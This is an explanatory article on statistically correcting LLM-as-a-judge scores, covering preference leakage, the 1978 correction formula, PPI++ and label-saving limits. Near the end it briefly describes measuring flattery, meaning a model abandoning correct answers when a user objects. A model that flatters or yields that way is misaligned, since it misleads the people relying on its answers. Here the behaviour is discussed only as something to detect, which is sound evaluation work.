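A project can also keep the same judge and correct the final score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a 1978 formula for this, which estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

People first label a sample of answers as good or bad. The sample shows what share of good answers the judge accepts, *q₁*, and what share of bad answers it rejects, *q₀*. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge will report

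$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If 70% of a student's answers are good, the judge correctly accepts 63% of all answers and mistakenly accepts another 9%, for a total of 72%. The formula gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, which is 70%.

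The formula also works for win rates, where a "good" answer is one that people prefer to the baseline's. Error bias is then *q₁* − *q₀*, which is 20 points for this judge. This judge can also underrate students. If 90% of the answers were good, it would report only 84%. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true score of 75%.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so samples of this size are too small to detect leakage that shifts the win rate by a few points.

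### When the sample leaves out the related student

In that test, each model had its own labelled sample. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model would require fewer labels, but preference leakage makes this unreliable.

Suppose the hypothetical judge still accepts 90% of good answers but rejects only 60% of bad answers from a student trained on a related model's data. If 70% of the student's answers are good, the judge accepts 63% + 12%, or 75%, of them all. A project that measured the judge on ordinary models would still use 70% for *q₀*. The formula would then give (0.75 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, which is also 75%, so the correction would appear to confirm the inflated score.

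Two of the five excess points come from the judge's ordinary errors, and the correction removes them. The other three come from leakage, and the correction increases them to five because it divides by 0.60. With a less accurate judge and a denominator of 0.30, they would become ten. If the sample includes the related student's answers, it will show that *q₀* is 60% for this student, and the formula gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50, or 70%.

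Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of good answers, but it becomes biased when the judge's error rates differ between the two, and leakage changes those rates. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the error rates vary between groups. A project could treat the related student's answers as a separate group.

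*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared sample can produce badly wrong estimates on real data. It compares Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
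| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Formula, shared sample | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting their scores with a shared sample made the error about 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4. Using separate samples removed the false confidence, but the formula's intervals were then too wide to be useful.

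PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by

$$\lambda\,(\text{judge's average on all answers} - \text{judge's average on the labelled answers})$$

The weight λ shrinks when the judge is poor, so a poor judge does less harm to the estimate. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overestimated its lead.

Mistral Large and Gemma 4 were both much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Family preference didn't cause these errors, since Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 much as Mistral Large did, even though both Gemma models are Google's. A shared correction can fail whenever a judge's accuracy differs between models, and leakage can cause such a difference.

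Fiedler recommends calculating *q₀* + *q₁* − 1 for each model and reporting the difference between models. A large difference is a useful warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the difference was no larger than chance could explain, yet the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead.

The check also needs many human labels. In the invented example, distinguishing a 60% rejection rate from a 70% one takes about 170 bad answers from each student. If 30% of answers are bad, people must label nearly 600 answers per student.

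### How many labels can a judge save?

With 600 human labels and no judge, a project can estimate a student's true score to within about 4 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no better than the model it scores, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even if the verdicts are free and unlimited.

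Suppose 90 of a student's 100 answers are good, and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, and there are only ten bad answers to find. Even if it catches all ten, it also wrongly flags ten good answers, so half of its flags are wrong.

In general, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most

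$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the student's own score, which gives the limit of two.

The proof assumes that every answer is either good or bad, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method must be unbiased for any model. The last condition suits preference leakage, because a project can't then assume that the judge treats all student models alike. Since the sample must be random, a project can't simply reuse labels from questions that were sent to people when judges disagreed.

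The theorem's condition on the judge's accuracy fits head-to-head comparisons less well. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time counts as better than a student with a 50% win rate, so the theorem doesn't apply. The saving in human labels is still modest. If that judge is equally accurate whichever answer is better, ρ² is 0.36 and each human label is as informative as about 1.6 labels without the judge.

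In Dorner and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench never made one label as useful as two. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, good-or-bad verdicts exceeded that level only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is looser when the judge is clearly better than the student. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the student could make each label as useful as up to four. Many students in leakage experiments are small models with far stronger judges, so the judges' verdicts may help more in evaluating them than in evaluating a new frontier model.

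Lee and colleagues also asked when their corrected score is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the easiest case, where the true score is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

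The votes may be part of the problem on Chatbot Arena. The team treated each vote as correct, but in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study people agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so even an excellent judge might not match 85% of such votes.

The two papers' limits turn out to be closely connected. With a random sample and unlimited verdicts, the variance of Lee and colleagues' corrected score, relative to that of human labels alone, is

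$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}$$

This ratio is below 1 only when ρ² is above 0.5, which a judge can't achieve under Dorner and colleagues' conditions. If the judge is no better than the student, the 1978 formula is therefore never more precise than counting the human labels. For the hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, the corrected score would also need about 1.7 times as many labels to be equally precise. PPI++ can still improve precision a little because it relies less on a weak judge.

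### Judges that accept too much

Real judges can be much worse than the invented judge at spotting bad answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge all the feedback. People spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Over a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

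Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The weakness also makes the correction formula fragile. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones, the denominator is 0.21, so the formula magnifies any extra leniency towards a related student almost fivefold. A sample of 100 labels would contain only seven or eight invalid items from which to measure that leniency.

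Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a veto, rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The second, a regression, uses human labels for some of the models to estimate every model's quality and every judge's error rates together. The table shows the largest error, across the labelled models, in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
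| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 points |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 points |

The veto is promising for panels that contain a few strict judges, though the team chose the threshold of four using the same labelled data. It would help less against leakage if every judge on the panel were lenient towards the student. The regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for all models. A student related to a judge would break that assumption, as it does with the simpler formula, unless the student was one of the labelled models.

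### Tasks that a program can check

A program can score some tasks without a judge by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key, running code against tests, or checking that a reply contains no commas. A student can't raise its score on these tasks by writing in a style that a judge likes, but its score may still be inflated if it was trained on the questions, as may have happened with Zephyr and TruthfulQA.

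These tests leave out much of what alignment research is about. A program can check whether a model followed the simplest instructions, and an answer key can check whether it was truthful where the facts are settled. Neither can establish whether advice was useful to the person who asked for it, whether a refusal was justified, or whether a reply to someone in distress was kind. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluators, describes model judges as flexible about meaning in a way that automatic metrics are not.

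Researchers can turn parts of these properties into checkable tests. To measure flattery, they can ask a question with a known answer, object when the model answers correctly, and count how often it gives in. To measure honesty about uncertainty, they can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Such tests cover only a narrow version of each property. A model that keeps its correct arithmetic answers when challenged may still praise a bad business plan.

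For other properties, neither human labels nor answer keys can supply a single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the rating criteria for many items have more than one valid interpretation. For example, two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is harmful because they understand "harmful" differently.

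A project can also use checkable tasks to test a related judge. It could have the judge read code from its related student and from an unrelated one, without running it, then run the code to see which programs fail. If the judge accepts failing code from the related student more often, and the two students' mistakes are equally hard to spot, the difference estimates leakage directly, without human labels. Programming is a good choice because it showed the most leakage of any question type in Li and colleagues' study. Mathematics showed the least, so it could make a biased judge look fair. The error rates from such a test shouldn't be used directly to correct results on open-ended questions, where the judge may be more or less lenient.
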